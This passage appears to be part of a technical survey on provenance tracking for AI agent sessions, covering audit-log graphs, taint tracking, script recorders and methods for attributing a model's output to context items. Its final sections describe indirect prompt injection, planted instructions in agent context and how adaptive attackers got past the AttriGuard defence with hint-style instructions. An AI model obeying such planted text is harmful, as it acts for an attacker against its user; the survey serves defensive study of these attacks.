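BEEP and MPI require modified programs. *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics* (Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar, 2020) introduced MORSE, which needs only an ordinary audit log. MORSE labels each file and process with an integrity score from 0 to 1, and treats anything below 0.5 as suspicious. Data from the network starts with a low score. A process that reads data takes the lower of its own score and the data's score.

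With no further rules, one suspicious input would mark everything the process wrote afterward. MORSE therefore weakens the labels of processes that run trusted code in two ways:

- **Attenuation:** when the process writes a file, MORSE adds 0.2 to the score it passes on. Data with a score of 0 leads to a file with 0.2, a second process can turn that into a file with 0.4, and a third process's output has 0.6 and is no longer suspicious.
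- **Decay:** the process's own score rises toward 0.75, and the remaining distance halves every quarter of a second.

If v₀ is the starting score and d is the fraction of the distance left after one period, the score after n periods is

vₙ = v₀dⁿ + 0.75(1 − dⁿ).

A process running suspicious code gets neither allowance.

Hossain and colleagues tested MORSE on logs from two DARPA exercises in which a separate team played the attackers. MORSE made attack graphs 35 times smaller on average without losing any relevant nodes, and it reduced the number of alarms by a factor of 11.4. It began to miss parts of the attacks when attenuation was above 0.25 or decay was more than about four times as fast.

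The quarter-second is based on the assumption that an attack is code in an input that exploits a flaw in the program. Such an attack usually succeeds or fails within 50 to 200 milliseconds. But an instruction on W could stay in an AI agent's context window for an hour before the model acts on it. Under the formula, a score of 0 rises above 0.5 after about 0.4 seconds, which is less time than many model responses take. By the time P0 edited config.yaml, its label from W would probably have decayed.

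The model's responses also arrive over the network. If the operator treats the provider's server as untrusted, each response lowers P0's score again, and whatever P0 writes immediately afterward looks suspicious whether or not P0 had read W. If the operator trusts the server, nothing renews the label from W. Neither setting distinguishes the writes that W influenced from the others.

### Ranking edges by rarity or relevance

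Another approach is to keep the full graph and choose which edges to follow or show first. Hossain and colleagues describe two systems that rank by rarity. PrioTracker prioritizes rare events, while NoDoze scores whole paths. Both need a representative record of normal activity, and an attacker can avoid detection by sticking to common operations. Ordinary work can also look rare. In one of the DARPA attacks, a harmless backup read many new files, so a rarity ranking would have put those reads near the top.

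AI agents are likely to have the same problem. The script clean.py did not exist before the session, and an agent's commands change with each task, so much of its routine work would count as rare.

A language model can instead judge relevance from the meaning of a command or file path. *MINOS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a backward trace among several AI agents. One proposes where to look next, and another writes the database query. If more than 50 events match, the first agent must narrow the search before any agent sees the results. For each remaining event, one agent argues that it belongs to the attack, another argues that it is harmless, and a third decides. A further agent keeps a running summary of the confirmed events.

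The team tested Minos on 14 attacks from public datasets. The attacks had an average of 24 true edges each. In the table, recall is the share of true edges that a method returned, and precision is the share of returned edges that were true. DepImpact scores edges by their features and passes the scores backward from the starting event.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Average edges returned |
|---|---|---|---|
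| NoDoze | 0.72 | 0.14 | 129 |
| DepImpact | 0.66 | 0.24 | 68 |
| A single AI agent with the same tools | 0.40 | 0.15 | 120 |
| Minos | 0.92 | 0.64 | 35 |

Minos gives an investigator far less to read, but it drops about two of the 24 true edges. In its worst case, it found only six of eight true edges. One of the attacker's techniques matched several stages of an attack, and Minos stopped before tracing the whole chain. The 50-event limit could also hide a true edge, but it helped overall on these attacks, since recall fell to 0.85 when the team removed it. A trace took 21 minutes on average, compared with seconds for NoDoze and DepImpact. The team also started each trace from an event already known to be part of the attack, which a real alert may not be.

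*SHERAGENT* (2026), by Li, Shen and colleagues, describes a system that a large internet company uses to investigate security alerts. SherAgent queries the logs, has a language model choose up to three events worth following, and repeats. If a record is missing, it widens the query and can join two events with an edge marked as a potential correlation. This is useful, but the edge is a guess and should stay distinguishable from recorded edges.

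SherAgent found the correct entry point 92.2% of the time across three runs on 175 cases, 125 of which had gaps in their logs. DepImpact found it in all 50 cases with complete logs and in none of the others. In production, SherAgent has processed 53,849 alerts. People checked 980 of them and found a success rate of over 96%. An investigation takes less than four minutes and costs under $0.10.

These success rates measure whether SherAgent found the attack's entry point. A run can succeed even if it drops true links elsewhere. For example, a write with five real inputs would lose at least two under the three-event limit. All three runs agreed in 88.5% of cases. In another 25 cases, which could not be resolved from the logs, SherAgent still reported an entry point two or three times per run.

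Both systems trace attacks backward and discard events that look harmless. An operator who wants every artifact of a session needs the harmless changes too, including a routine edit to config.yaml. For that purpose, using the model to rank results is safer than using it to delete them, and keeping the full graph lets the operator expand a branch the model rejected.

### Treating each turn as a unit

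A harness also runs a loop, and each turn could be treated as a unit. BEEP and MPI work because most units are largely independent and the few links between them are easy to identify. A harness's turns are less independent because the context window carries earlier messages and tool results into every later turn.

Suppose P0 reads its two files in turn 1, fetches W in turn 2, writes clean.py in turn 3, launches P1 in turn 4, edits config.yaml in turn 5 and pushes in turn 6. If the graph treated each turn as independent, it would lose all 12 dependencies, including the four real ones, and would show clean.py with no inputs.

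BEEP's method for finding links between units would probably not prevent this. A harness typically keeps its message history in one object that every turn reads and extends. That object resembles Apache's log buffer, so BEEP would exclude it. MPI's annotations suit a harness better, because the harness's developer could mark the turn as the task and the context window as a channel. The harness would also have to log which items each prompt contained. Otherwise the channel would connect every turn to everything before it, just as the process node did.

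The model writes all the tool requests in a response before it receives any of their results, so if one response contains requests to fetch W and write clean.py, the text of clean.py cannot come from that fetch. A dependency can still arise when a tool reads data itself, as an editing tool does when it opens the old file, or when one tool call reads a file that another has just written.

A turn's outputs can therefore depend on the items in its prompt, on anything that influenced those items, and on what its tools read directly. The table applies this rule to four cases.

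| Case | Dependencies the split may drop | Dependencies it must keep |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh session in a harness that was already running | Inputs that only earlier sessions read | Files that carry over, such as project instructions, saved notes and earlier outputs |
| A long session with its full history | Files that the harness read but neither sent to the model nor used to run tools; results from other tool calls in the same turn, unless they passed through a file or process | Every item in the prompt, however old |
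| A session after the harness has summarised its history | Only what the split could already drop before the summary | Every summarised item → the summary → each later turn |
| A subagent with a short brief | Inputs of other subagents; anything the parent reads after writing the brief | The parent's context → the brief → the subagent, and the subagent's report → the parent |

Splitting a process node by session can remove many false dependencies. If one harness process handles ten sessions in a row, each with 20 reads followed by five writes, a single process node implies 5,500 dependencies, while splitting it by session leaves 1,000. Bao and colleagues start a new chain for each independent prompt in AgentLoupe for the same reason. The split is safe only if each new session rereads any files that carry over from earlier ones. If the harness kept a copy of the project instructions in memory,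 no new file event would show the connection, and the harness would have to log it.

In a long session, splitting by turn rules out almost no dependencies. Suppose each of 200 turns reads one file and then writes another, with the model requesting both at once. The process node implies 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 dependencies. The split can rule out only the 200 between a read and a write in the same turn, which leaves 19,900. A literal BEEP-style split would keep those 200 false dependencies and drop all the others, including every real one.

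When the history no longer fits in the context window, a harness can ask the model to summarise it and continue from the summary. README.md then leaves the prompt, but its instruction about config.yaml may survive in the summary. A recorder that looked only for the original text would miss this true dependency. To keep it, the recorder should treat the summary as the output of a model call that used the whole history. If that history had 200 items and the session later writes 50 files, the summary node has 200 incoming edges and leads to 50 outputs, so the graph again implies 10,000 dependencies.

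Minos provides some evidence that summaries affect later decisions. When Wang and colleagues removed its running summary of the attack, recall fell from 0.92 to 0.72, because the agents lacked the summary's information about earlier events and rejected true events that made sense only in light of them.

A subagent is an AI agent that another agent starts for part of a task, with its own context window. Suppose a parent agent has read 100 files and gives short briefs to five subagents. Each subagent reads 40 files and then writes ten, all inside the same harness process. If all the reads come before the writes, a single node for the process implies 300 × 50 = 15,000 dependencies. If each subagent has its own node and the subagents exchange no files, each written file is linked only to the parent's 100 files and the 40 that its own subagent read, which leaves 140 × 50 = 7,000 dependencies.

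Of those 7,000, 5,000 run from the parent's 100 files through the briefs. An operator who wants to know whether text from W was copied into a subagent's output through the brief can reasonably drop them. A brief such as "count the rows in data.csv" plainly contains no text from W. But W may have been the reason the parent asked for the count, so a trace of everything that could have influenced the output has to keep the link.

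## Tracking data inside a process and inside a script

A graph built from system calls treats P1 as a single node, with data.csv going in and summary.csv coming out. Splitting the process into units doesn't help, because P1 is a short script that does one job. To find out which parts of data.csv ended up in summary.csv, a recorder has to follow the data through P1's memory. It can track the data at the level of machine instructions, which works for most programs but is slow, or at the level of the programming language, which gives results a person can read but covers only programs in that language.

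### Labels on bytes

Dynamic information-flow tracking, also called dynamic taint analysis, labels each byte that a program reads from a chosen source. Whenever an instruction copies or combines data, the tracker copies the labels too. When the program writes a file, the labels show where the written bytes came from.

Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, set out the copying as formal rules. Their labels are single bits, but a tracker can also keep different sources apart. If L(x) is the set of labels on x, the usual rules are:

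- **Input:** x = read(s) gives L(x) = {s}.
- **Constant:** x = 5 gives L(x) = ∅.
- **Copy:** x = y gives L(x) = L(y).
- **Arithmetic:** x = y + z gives L(x) = L(y) ∪ L(z), and likewise for other operations.
- **Lookup:** x = M[i], which loads the value at position i in memory, gives L(x) = L(M[i]). Some trackers add L(i).

Suppose the following program reads the number 120 from data.csv:

```
1  amount = read("data.csv")
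2  double = amount + amount
3  large = 0
4  if amount > 100: large = 1
5  zero = amount - amount
```

The table applies the rules to each line, with D as the label for data.csv.

| Line | Value assigned | Label under the rules | Does the value depend on data.csv? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amount = 120 | D | Yes |
| 2 | double = 240 | D | Yes |
| 3 | large = 0 | None | No |
| 4 | large = 1 | None | Yes |
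| 5 | zero = 0 | D | No |

Lines 1 and 2 are explicit flows, in which the data itself moves through copying or arithmetic. Line 4 is an implicit flow, in which the data only influences a decision. The program assigns the constant 1, which has no label, but anyone who reads *large* learns whether the amount was over 100. The rules miss this dependency. On line 5 they label the result as dependent on the file, although it is zero whatever the file contains.

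A tracker can fix line 4 by giving everything assigned inside a branch the label of the branch's condition, but this works only when the branch runs. With an amount of 120, *large* gets the label D. With an amount of 50, the program skips the assignment and *large* keeps the unlabelled 0 from line 3, even though that 0 also reveals something about the amount. Schwartz and colleagues point out that a tracker cannot work out such dependencies from one execution, because they depend on what the program would have done on the other path. Static analysis, which examines the code without running it, can cover both paths.

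Following every branch creates too many labels. Irshad and colleagues cite an earlier study of standard benchmark programs in which doing so linked each output to almost every input, with up to 97% false positives. Most trackers therefore ignore implicit flows and accept the missing labels.

Lookups cause similar trouble. If a tracker labels whatever a program finds at a labelled position, an attack detector that uses those labels raises an alarm on nearly every normal run of the network tool tcpdump, which uses the first byte of a packet to choose a function from a table. If the tracker doesn't label these values, labels disappear in ordinary programs. For example, the standard Python interpreter keeps one shared copy of each small whole number. When a script converts the text "7" from data.csv into a number, the interpreter calculates the position of the shared 7 and returns that copy,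 which has no label.

### What byte-level tracking costs

A tracker has to do extra work for almost every instruction that moves data. *libdft* (Kemerlis, Portokalidis and colleagues, 2012) describes a tracker for unmodified Linux programs, designed to keep this work small. The tracker uses Pin, an Intel tool that rewrites a program's instructions as the program runs, to insert the code that copies labels. It stores the labels in a separate area of memory, using either one bit or one byte for each byte of data. A one-byte label can distinguish only eight sources, so libdft could not separate 200 input files in one run.

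Common command-line tools, such as gzip and tar, took between 1.14 and 6.03 times as long under libdft. Firefox took seven to eight times as long to display web pages, and a benchmark of its JavaScript engine ran about 14 times slower. Firefox compiles JavaScript at run time, which seems to interfere with Pin's rewriting. Kemerlis and colleagues expect large slowdowns with other language interpreters too, so libdft is poorly suited to a Python script like clean.py.

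The team tested libdft by using it to build a detector for attacks that take control of a program through data from the network, and the detector stopped all four exploits they tried. Detecting these attacks is easier than tracking provenance, because the detector only has to check for labels when the program jumps to a new instruction. libdft ignores implicit flows and the processor's floating-point and SSE registers. Numerical libraries do much of their arithmetic in those registers, so totals in summary.csv would probably lose their labels.

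The more recent *podft* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2023) still puts the slowdown for large programs at more than a factor of ten. At that rate, an AI agent's two-minute build would take over 20 minutes.

### ProTracer: labels on units and files

*ProTracer* (Ma, Zhang and Xu, 2016) avoids most of this work by labelling whole files and BEEP's units of execution instead of bytes. When a unit reads something, ProTracer adds a label to the unit's set in memory. It writes to its log only when a program makes a lasting change, starts another process or sends data out.

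If P1 also used a temporary file, ProTracer would handle it like this:

1. P0 starts P1. ProTracer logs the new process with P0's current labels.
2. P1 reads clean.py and data.csv. ProTracer adds a label for each file to P1's set and logs nothing.
3. P1 writes tmp.csv. ProTracer puts an entry in a memory buffer.
4. P1 deletes tmp.csv. No other process has read the file, so ProTracer removes its entry from the buffer.
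5. P1 writes summary.csv. ProTracer logs the write with the labels for P1, clean.py and data.csv.

The label for data.csv contains only the file and a time. To trace the file's earlier history, an investigator looks up the last logged write to data.csv before that time. Leaving this history out of the label keeps the label sets small and lets ProTracer process events from different programs in parallel.

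In a test with five emulated users, ProTracer produced an average of 13 MB of log per day, compared with about 1 GB for BEEP. It slowed servers by less than 7% and other programs by less than 3.5%. In five simulated attacks, it identified the same sources and processes as BEEP and produced smaller graphs.

However, ProTracer would add little precision when tracing an AI agent's scripts. It treats a program without an event loop as one unit, so summary.csv gets a label for every file P1 read before writing it, just as in the coarse graph. ProTracer also does not record reads that had no later effect, so if an AI agent's command opened a credentials file and then wrote and sent nothing, the file would not appear in the log. The log is therefore adequate for finding changed artifacts but not for checking what the AI agent had access to.

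### RAIN: record now, track later

RAIN (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2017) postpones byte-level tracking until an investigator needs a precise answer. It records each process in enough detail to repeat its execution exactly. It can later replay the relevant processes on a separate machine and track their data during the replay.

Replay works because a program that receives the same inputs in the same order executes the same instructions. Those inputs include more than files, so RAIN has to save:

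- the result of every system call, including the data that arrived from files and the network;
- signals and messages from other processes;
- the order in which the program's threads took turns;
- random numbers and readings of the processor's clock.

Processes that share memory must run together during replay, because each can change what the others read. RAIN starts recording whenever a program starts, so nobody has to guess which processes will matter.

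RAIN starts an investigation with an ordinary trace through the coarse graph, and this trace rules out most processes. It then discards every read-write pair in which the read came after the write. For the remaining pairs, it runs the replay at normal speed up to the first relevant read, tracks bytes from there to the last relevant write, and stops.

In one test, a compromised Firefox extension read several confidential files and sent data to an attacker. The coarse graph could not show which files had leaked, but the replay showed that only one had. The team ran 15 queries on this case and on four attacks from a DARPA exercise. In the coarse graphs, between 29% and 91% of the dependencies were false. After replay, 13 queries had no false dependencies. In the other two, 13% and 23% of the dependencies were still false because the tracker had followed too many control-flow decisions. RAIN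 had to replay only about 6% of the process groups between the two ends of a query. Five timed queries took 6 to 51 minutes.

Recording slowed processor-heavy benchmarks by 3.22%. It slowed work with a lot of input and output, such as copying the Linux source code or compiling a library, by up to 50%. Much of a coding agent's work also involves a lot of input and output. A desktop produced 2.5 to 4 GB of recordings a day, and compiling one library produced 740 MB.

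Record and replay is particularly useful for a harness. Because the model's responses arrive over the network, RAIN would save them and supply them again when it replayed P0. Calling the model again might produce a different response and a different session. However, the RAIN prototype ran on a 32-bit version of Ubuntu from 2012, so an operator could not simply install it on a current machine.

### Tracing library calls

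Tracing calls to shared libraries shows which part of a program made a system call, with much less overhead than tracking bytes. *Lprov* (Wang, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) redirects each library's functions through small wrappers that keep a list of the calls in progress. When the program makes a system call, a kernel module saves the current list with the event.

The team reproduced an attack in which a malicious library stole private keys from the login program ssh. Because ssh normally reads a private key and opens a network connection, the theft looked the same as an ordinary login in BEEP's graph. Lprov's graph showed that both the read and the connection came from the start-up code of a library that should not have been doing either.

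Opening a browser and visiting one news story took more than 18.2 million library calls but only about 753,000 system calls. Lprov saves only call lists that end in a system call, which kept its average overhead to 7%. For P1, it could show whether the interpreter or a compiled data library had opened data.csv, but not which values from the file reached summary.csv. A program that includes its libraries in its own executable would bypass Lprov's wrappers, because it doesn't look up library functions when it starts.

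### Recording a script from within its language

A recorder inside a language interpreter can use the names in the script instead of memory addresses. *noWorkflow* (Murta, Braganholo and colleagues, 2014) introduced a recorder for ordinary Python scripts. According to the noWorkflow documentation, users can run a script unchanged with the command "now run".

Before the run, noWorkflow parses the script to list the functions it defines, and records the environment, such as the installed modules. During the run, it records function calls with their arguments, return values and timing, using Python's profiling interface, which reports each call and return. It also saves the files the script opens, and can record how values pass from one variable to another. *noWorkflow*, a later paper on the tool by Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, describes how it also keeps a history of the script's changes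 between runs. That history would be useful when an AI agent rewrites clean.py several times before it works.

Suppose clean.py uses pandas, a Python library for tables, and contains these lines:

```
df = pd.read_csv("data.csv")
paid = df[df["status"] == "paid"]
totals = paid.groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
totals.to_csv("summary.csv")
```

The kernel's record is data.csv → P1 → summary.csv. A recorder of variables adds the steps between them, data.csv → df → paid → totals → summary.csv. Neither record separates the columns, because each variable holds a whole table. For that, the recorder has to know what each pandas operation does. Chapman, Missier and colleagues, in *Capturing and Querying Fine-grained Provenance of Preprocessing Pipelines in Data Science*, take this approach and trace individual elements of a table through the steps that prepare it. If data.csv has four columns, a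 complete record for clean.py would show the following:

| Column in data.csv | What clean.py does with it | Effect on summary.csv |
|---|---|---|
| region | Groups the rows by it | Its values appear in the output |
| amount | Adds it up for each region | The totals are calculated from it |
| status | Keeps the rows marked "paid" | It changes the totals, but its values don't appear |
| email | Nothing | None |

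The operator can use this record to answer questions that the kernel's graph can't resolve. If somebody finds an error in the email column, the operator can leave summary.csv alone. The operator can also confirm that no email addresses ended up in a published file. The status column is another implicit flow. A tool that followed only copied and calculated values would leave it out, so an operator who found wrong statuses would conclude that the totals were still correct.

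Notebooks require more provenance tracking because a user can run cells in any order and replace them. *Collecting and Analyzing Provenance on Interactive Notebooks* (Pimentel, 2015) gives an example in which a user has overwritten one cell with another. The notebook's own record doesn't show where some of the variables came from, what a function inside a cell returned, or what an input file contained. Running noWorkflow inside the notebook adds this information.

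Other tools are simpler but record less detail. Alpaca, from *Facilitating the sharing of electrophysiology data analysis results through in-depth provenance capture* (2023), requires small changes to the script and records the inputs and outputs of chosen functions, much like Flowcept's decorators. *yProv4DV* (2026) describes a library that intercepts a Python script's file reads and writes, and packages the source code and outputs of each run. If the package also includes the input files, somebody can rerun the script later under a more detailed recorder.

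The finest level of tracking records single arithmetic operations. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (Abramyan, Ala'anzy and Saeed, 2026) describes a method that replaces ordinary numbers in a Java program with objects that record every operation on them. The resulting graph is enough to repeat the calculation exactly, or with a changed input, without the original source code. Programs ran 2.1 to 10.4 times slower with this tracking. When the researchers reconstructed a published calibration of a measuring instrument, they could not recover seven of its 13 inputs from the published record, which illustrates how much information can be lost if it isn't recorded during the run.

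### Scripts that an AI agent writes and throws away

These tools were designed for scripts that people keep and rerun. An AI agent may write a Python script, run it once, and then do the next step in another language or in the shell. *ExecWeave* (2026) describes a typical chain in which a tool call starts a shell, the shell starts a language runtime, and the runtime reads source files and writes a report. A recorder for one language covers only part of this chain.

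For example, the AI agent might replace clean.py with this command:

```
grep paid data.csv | python total.py > summary.csv
```

Here grep opens data.csv, and the shell opens summary.csv. The Python script only reads lines from a pipe and prints results, so noWorkflow would record neither file name. A kernel recorder that handles pipes correctly would connect both files to the script. The two records are therefore most useful when joined by the script's process ID and start time.

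A harness could run "now run clean.py" whenever the AI agent asks for "python clean.py", but this fails if a Makefile or another program starts the script. noWorkflow also records a call into a compiled library as a single step, however much the library does inside. If the library opens a file without going through Python, a recorder in the interpreter may miss the file, although the kernel would still record it.

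*YesWorkflow* (2015) isn't tied to one programming language because it reads the description of a script from its comments. The script's author marks the inputs and outputs of each step in comments, and the tool draws the workflow from them. An AI agent could easily add such comments to every script it writes. But they would be the agent's own account of what the script is supposed to do, so they need to be checked against a record of the run.

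Since 2025, researchers have used language models to add the missing instrumentation. *An LLM-guided platform for multi-granular collection and management of data provenance* (2025) describes a system that uses a model to rewrite a data-preparation script so that a recorder can capture each step. According to Abramyan and colleagues, one system of this type, PROLIT, offers four levels of detail, from a rough outline to the dependencies of every cell in a table. The model has to rewrite the script before each run, which adds a model call. The rewritten script might also behave differently from the original, so the harness should save both versions.

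A model can also read the script afterward and work out the dependencies without changing anything. This suits throwaway scripts, because the harness's log already contains their text. *Schema Lineage Extraction at Scale* (2025) tests whether models can name a given column's source table and describe the transformations and aggregations, using pipelines written in several languages. Larger models consistently did better. In early experiments for *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025), GPT-3.5 could trace data through one function but not from one function to the next. That model is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

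The same paper proposes checking a model's answers against recorded provenance, which is sensible however good the model is. If the model concludes that clean.py reads only data.csv, but the kernel recorded it reading settings.json too, the answer is incomplete. The check works for files but not for columns. If the model overlooked the filter on the status column, the kernel's record would not reveal the mistake.

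### When the extra detail is worth its cost

The coarse graph is the best starting point for finding every artifact of a session. Finer tracking mostly removes edges, so it can shorten the list of affected files but rarely adds to it. It can also miss labels, so an operator should hesitate to remove a file from the list just because byte-level tracking finds no path to it from data.csv. The data may have affected the file through an implicit flow.

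Byte-level tracking is worthwhile for a few important questions, such as which of 200 files a process sent to an outside server. It needs a recording like RAIN's, which the operator must start before knowing whether such a question will come up. Column-level capture makes sense for analyses whose numbers people will rely on, especially if the same script runs every week. For a one-off script, it usually takes less work to save the script and its inputs, then examine them or rerun the script if a problem appears.

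None of these methods can follow data through a model on a provider's server. Suppose a byte-level tracker labels the text of W when P0 fetches it. The label follows the text into the prompt and out through the socket, but is lost once the text leaves the machine. The response is labeled as coming from the provider's server, and so is the new config.yaml. RAIN treats remote machines as black boxes. Ji, Lee and colleagues extend the labels across several machines in *Enabling Refinable Cross-Host Attack Investigation with Efficient Data Flow Tagging and Tracking*, but the provider would have to run the tracker too. A recorder in the harness's own language does slightly better because it can link the response to the call's arguments, but those arguments contain the whole prompt, so the link doesn't show which parts the response depended on. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data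 Processing* (2026) therefore infers which inputs a response depended on instead of tracking them.

Running the model locally would not solve the problem. To choose each word, a language model scores every candidate by combining numbers from the entire prompt, so under the arithmetic rule every score would carry every label. The software then picks a word by comparing the scores, which is an implicit flow. A tracker that ignores implicit flows would lose all the labels at that point, and one that follows them would attach every label in the prompt to every word of the response.

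## Which inputs in the context window influenced a write

Suppose the edit to config.yaml wrongly set the text encoding to latin-1. The provenance graph has a path from the web page W to the edit, so an operator may ask whether W influenced the edit. As with the survey relations Use, Derive and Depend-on, "influenced" could mean that W was in the prompt, that the edit repeats or uses something from W, or that the edit would have been different without W (counterfactual influence). The table shows how these meanings differ.

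| What W contained | In the prompt? | Edit repeats it? | Edit different without W? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice about an unrelated program | Yes | No | No |
| A recommendation of latin-1 that README.md also makes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The only recommendation of latin-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A remark that the data came from an old program, from which the model inferred the encoding | Yes | No | Yes |

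The graph is identical in all four cases. A kernel recorder alone can't even establish that W was in the prompt, because it records only that W reached the harness. The harness's log is needed for that. Wang and colleagues' survey of provenance for AI agents treats a path of this kind as a candidate link, meaning that content may have passed along it.

### Looking for repeated text

The easiest evidence of use to find is a value that appears in both an input and the output. *ContextRender* (Kashmira, Dantanarayana et al., 2026) searches for such values to decide which earlier tool results an AI agent should keep in its prompt. It looks for exact matches in later messages and tool calls, and credits each match to the first tool result that contained the value. If n earlier results contain the value, the match counts 1/n. Suppose README.md and W both contain "latin-1", and README.md came first.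 README.md gets a score of 1/2 and W gets nothing, even if the model took the value from W.

Exact matching also misses cases where an agent uses information without copying it. In one of the team's examples, an agent looks up three roommates in a contact list and works out that it should split a dinner bill four ways. The result depends on the number of names in the list, not on any text copied from it.

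An AI agent can also cite its inputs as it works. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 cases from a simulated banking assistant whose agents had listed their inputs under short names such as "in-3". The team gave the logs to a second language model, Sonnet, without the table that linked these names to records. In 26 of the 28 cases that needed the table, Sonnet named a source anyway, and 22 of those guesses were right. A harness that asks for citations should therefore save the table with the log. Even with the table, a citation records only what the agent reported using.

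### Removing inputs and measuring the output

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tests influence directly by repeatedly removing random parts of the context, measuring the probability of the original response each time, and fitting a simple formula to the results.

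Let v be a list of ones and zeros that marks which of the d parts to keep, and let f(v) be the probability of the original response with only those parts in the context. ContextCite converts f to a logit, which can take any value, and approximates it with a sum:

g(v) = ln( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weight wⱼ is the score of part j. ContextCite finds the weights from n random removals by minimising

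(1/2n) Σᵢ ( g(vᵢ) − b − w·vᵢ )² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The second term, a LASSO penalty, pushes small weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few parts of the context.

Here is a small case with invented numbers for the edit to config.yaml:

| README.md | data.csv | W | Probability of the edit | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Kept | 0.881 | 2 |
| Removed | Kept | Kept | 0.731 | 1 |
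| Kept | Kept | Removed | 0.119 | −2 |
| Removed | Removed | Removed | 0.047 | −3 |

Without the penalty, the only solution is b = −3, with weights of 1 for README.md, 0 for data.csv and 4 for W. The penalty would shrink the weights slightly. W influenced the edit most, and README.md made it somewhat more likely.

Removing one part of the context at a time takes one model call per part, and the Wikipedia articles in one test set averaged 166 sentences. ContextCite needed only 32 calls, because the number required grows mainly with how many parts affect the response. The team tested it with two small models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three sets of question-answering and summarisation tasks. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the probability of the original response fell. With 32 calls, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention,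 gradients, similarity of meaning and removing one part at a time.

ContextCite was also good at finding planted instructions, ranking the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, and in 85% of 22 computer-optimised attacks on the same model. The paper's main text gives the rate as more than 95%, which is true only of the first set. One of the instructions ContextCite failed to rank first changed the answer only slightly, as a wrong setting in a long edit would. An operator should therefore score the word "latin-1" rather than the whole response, which ContextCite allows with almost no extra computation.

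### When two inputs say the same thing

If README.md and W both recommend latin-1, removing either may change nothing. A test that removes one part at a time then gives both a score of zero, although the edit depended on having at least one of them. Suppose the probability is 0.953 with either or both, and 0.047 with neither. The logits are 3, 3, 3 and −3, and the best linear fit without a penalty gives each input a weight of 3:

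| Kept | Actual probability | Probability from the linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.953 | 0.989 |
| README.md only | 0.953 | 0.818 |
| W only | 0.953 | 0.818 |
| Neither | 0.047 | 0.182 |

The fit correctly shows that both inputs matter, but it wrongly predicts that removing only one makes the edit less likely. Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs can be added, also give each input a score of 3. The edit would have been the same without W, but neither score shows this.

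Randomly removing context items is more likely to miss a recommendation's influence when the context contains more copies of it. If ten items contain the recommendation and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all ten are removed together in one of every 1,024 trials on average. A run of 32 trials has about a 3% chance of including that case, so the recommendation would usually appear to have no influence. Copies are common in an AI agent's context because the agent rereads files and quotes them in its own messages.

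Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear formula to fail when many sources repeat the same information, and suggest checking its predictions on a few removals it was not fitted to. The operator can also search the prompt for "latin-1", remove every item that contains it, and restore them one at a time. If W alone and README.md alone each bring the edit back, both need correcting.

### Attention and gradients

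Attention weights are numbers inside a language model that set how much each token draws on each earlier token. Reading them takes a single pass through the model, but their plain average is an unreliable measure of influence. In the ContextCite tests, averaging performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which uses removal tests to learn which parts of the attention mechanism are reliable. AT2 performs about as well as methods that need many removals, with much less computation.

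Redundancy also lowers attention weights. The weights for one output token add up to one, so if ten tokens in the context match it equally well, none can have a weight above 0.1. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by averaging scores from random subsets of the context, in which fewer copies appear together. Within each passage, it counts only the tokens with the highest weights.

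The AttnTrace paper tests its method on question-answering tasks with planted passages that support a false answer. On one set, 95% of the passages AttnTrace returned were planted, and it found 95% of the planted passages. Both figures were 80% for *TracLLM* (2025), which speeds up Shapley-type scoring for long contexts. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per response, and TracLLM took more than 100. Other tests used contexts that averaged between 10,600 and 18,400 words, which is closer to the length of a coding session. But a planted passage is written to determine the answer, so these results are weaker evidence of how well AttnTrace would trace an ordinary edit that several inputs each influenced a little.

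Gradients measure how much the probability of the output would change if the numbers representing an input token changed very slightly. Computing them takes one forward and one backward pass, but the effect of a tiny change poorly predicts the effect of removing the input entirely. ContextCite did better than gradients in its own team's tests.

Tracing by attention or gradients requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't offer. For these models, AttnTrace gives the same prompt and response to an open model and traces that instead. This probably works for a blatant planted instruction, which would stand out to most models. It is less convincing for a choice of encoding, because the open model might have relied on a different input than the closed model did.

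### Running the step again

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, test tool calls before an AI agent carries them out. Their aim is to stop indirect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the agent reads. They define the control effect of the tool results on a proposed call c as

CE(c) = ln p(c) − ln p₀(c)

where p is the probability of the call given the real tool results, and p₀ is its probability given versions that still inform the model but no longer steer it. Closed models may not reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison with one extra run:

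1. A language model rewrites each new tool result. It turns structured data into plain sentences and changes "you should send the report" into "the text states that the report should be sent". A stricter setting also weakens stated reasons.
2. The AI agent's model chooses its next action again, with the same earlier actions but the rewritten results.
3. AttriGuard allows the original call if the new run contains the same call. If only the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task.

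No attack succeeded against AttriGuard in 882 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. Without a defence, the average success rate was 17% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15% on Llama 3.3 70B. Attackers who knew the defence and had 200 attempts per case succeeded in four of 61 cases on Gemini and six of 61 on Llama. They did so by reducing their instruction to a hint that more information was available on a certain website.

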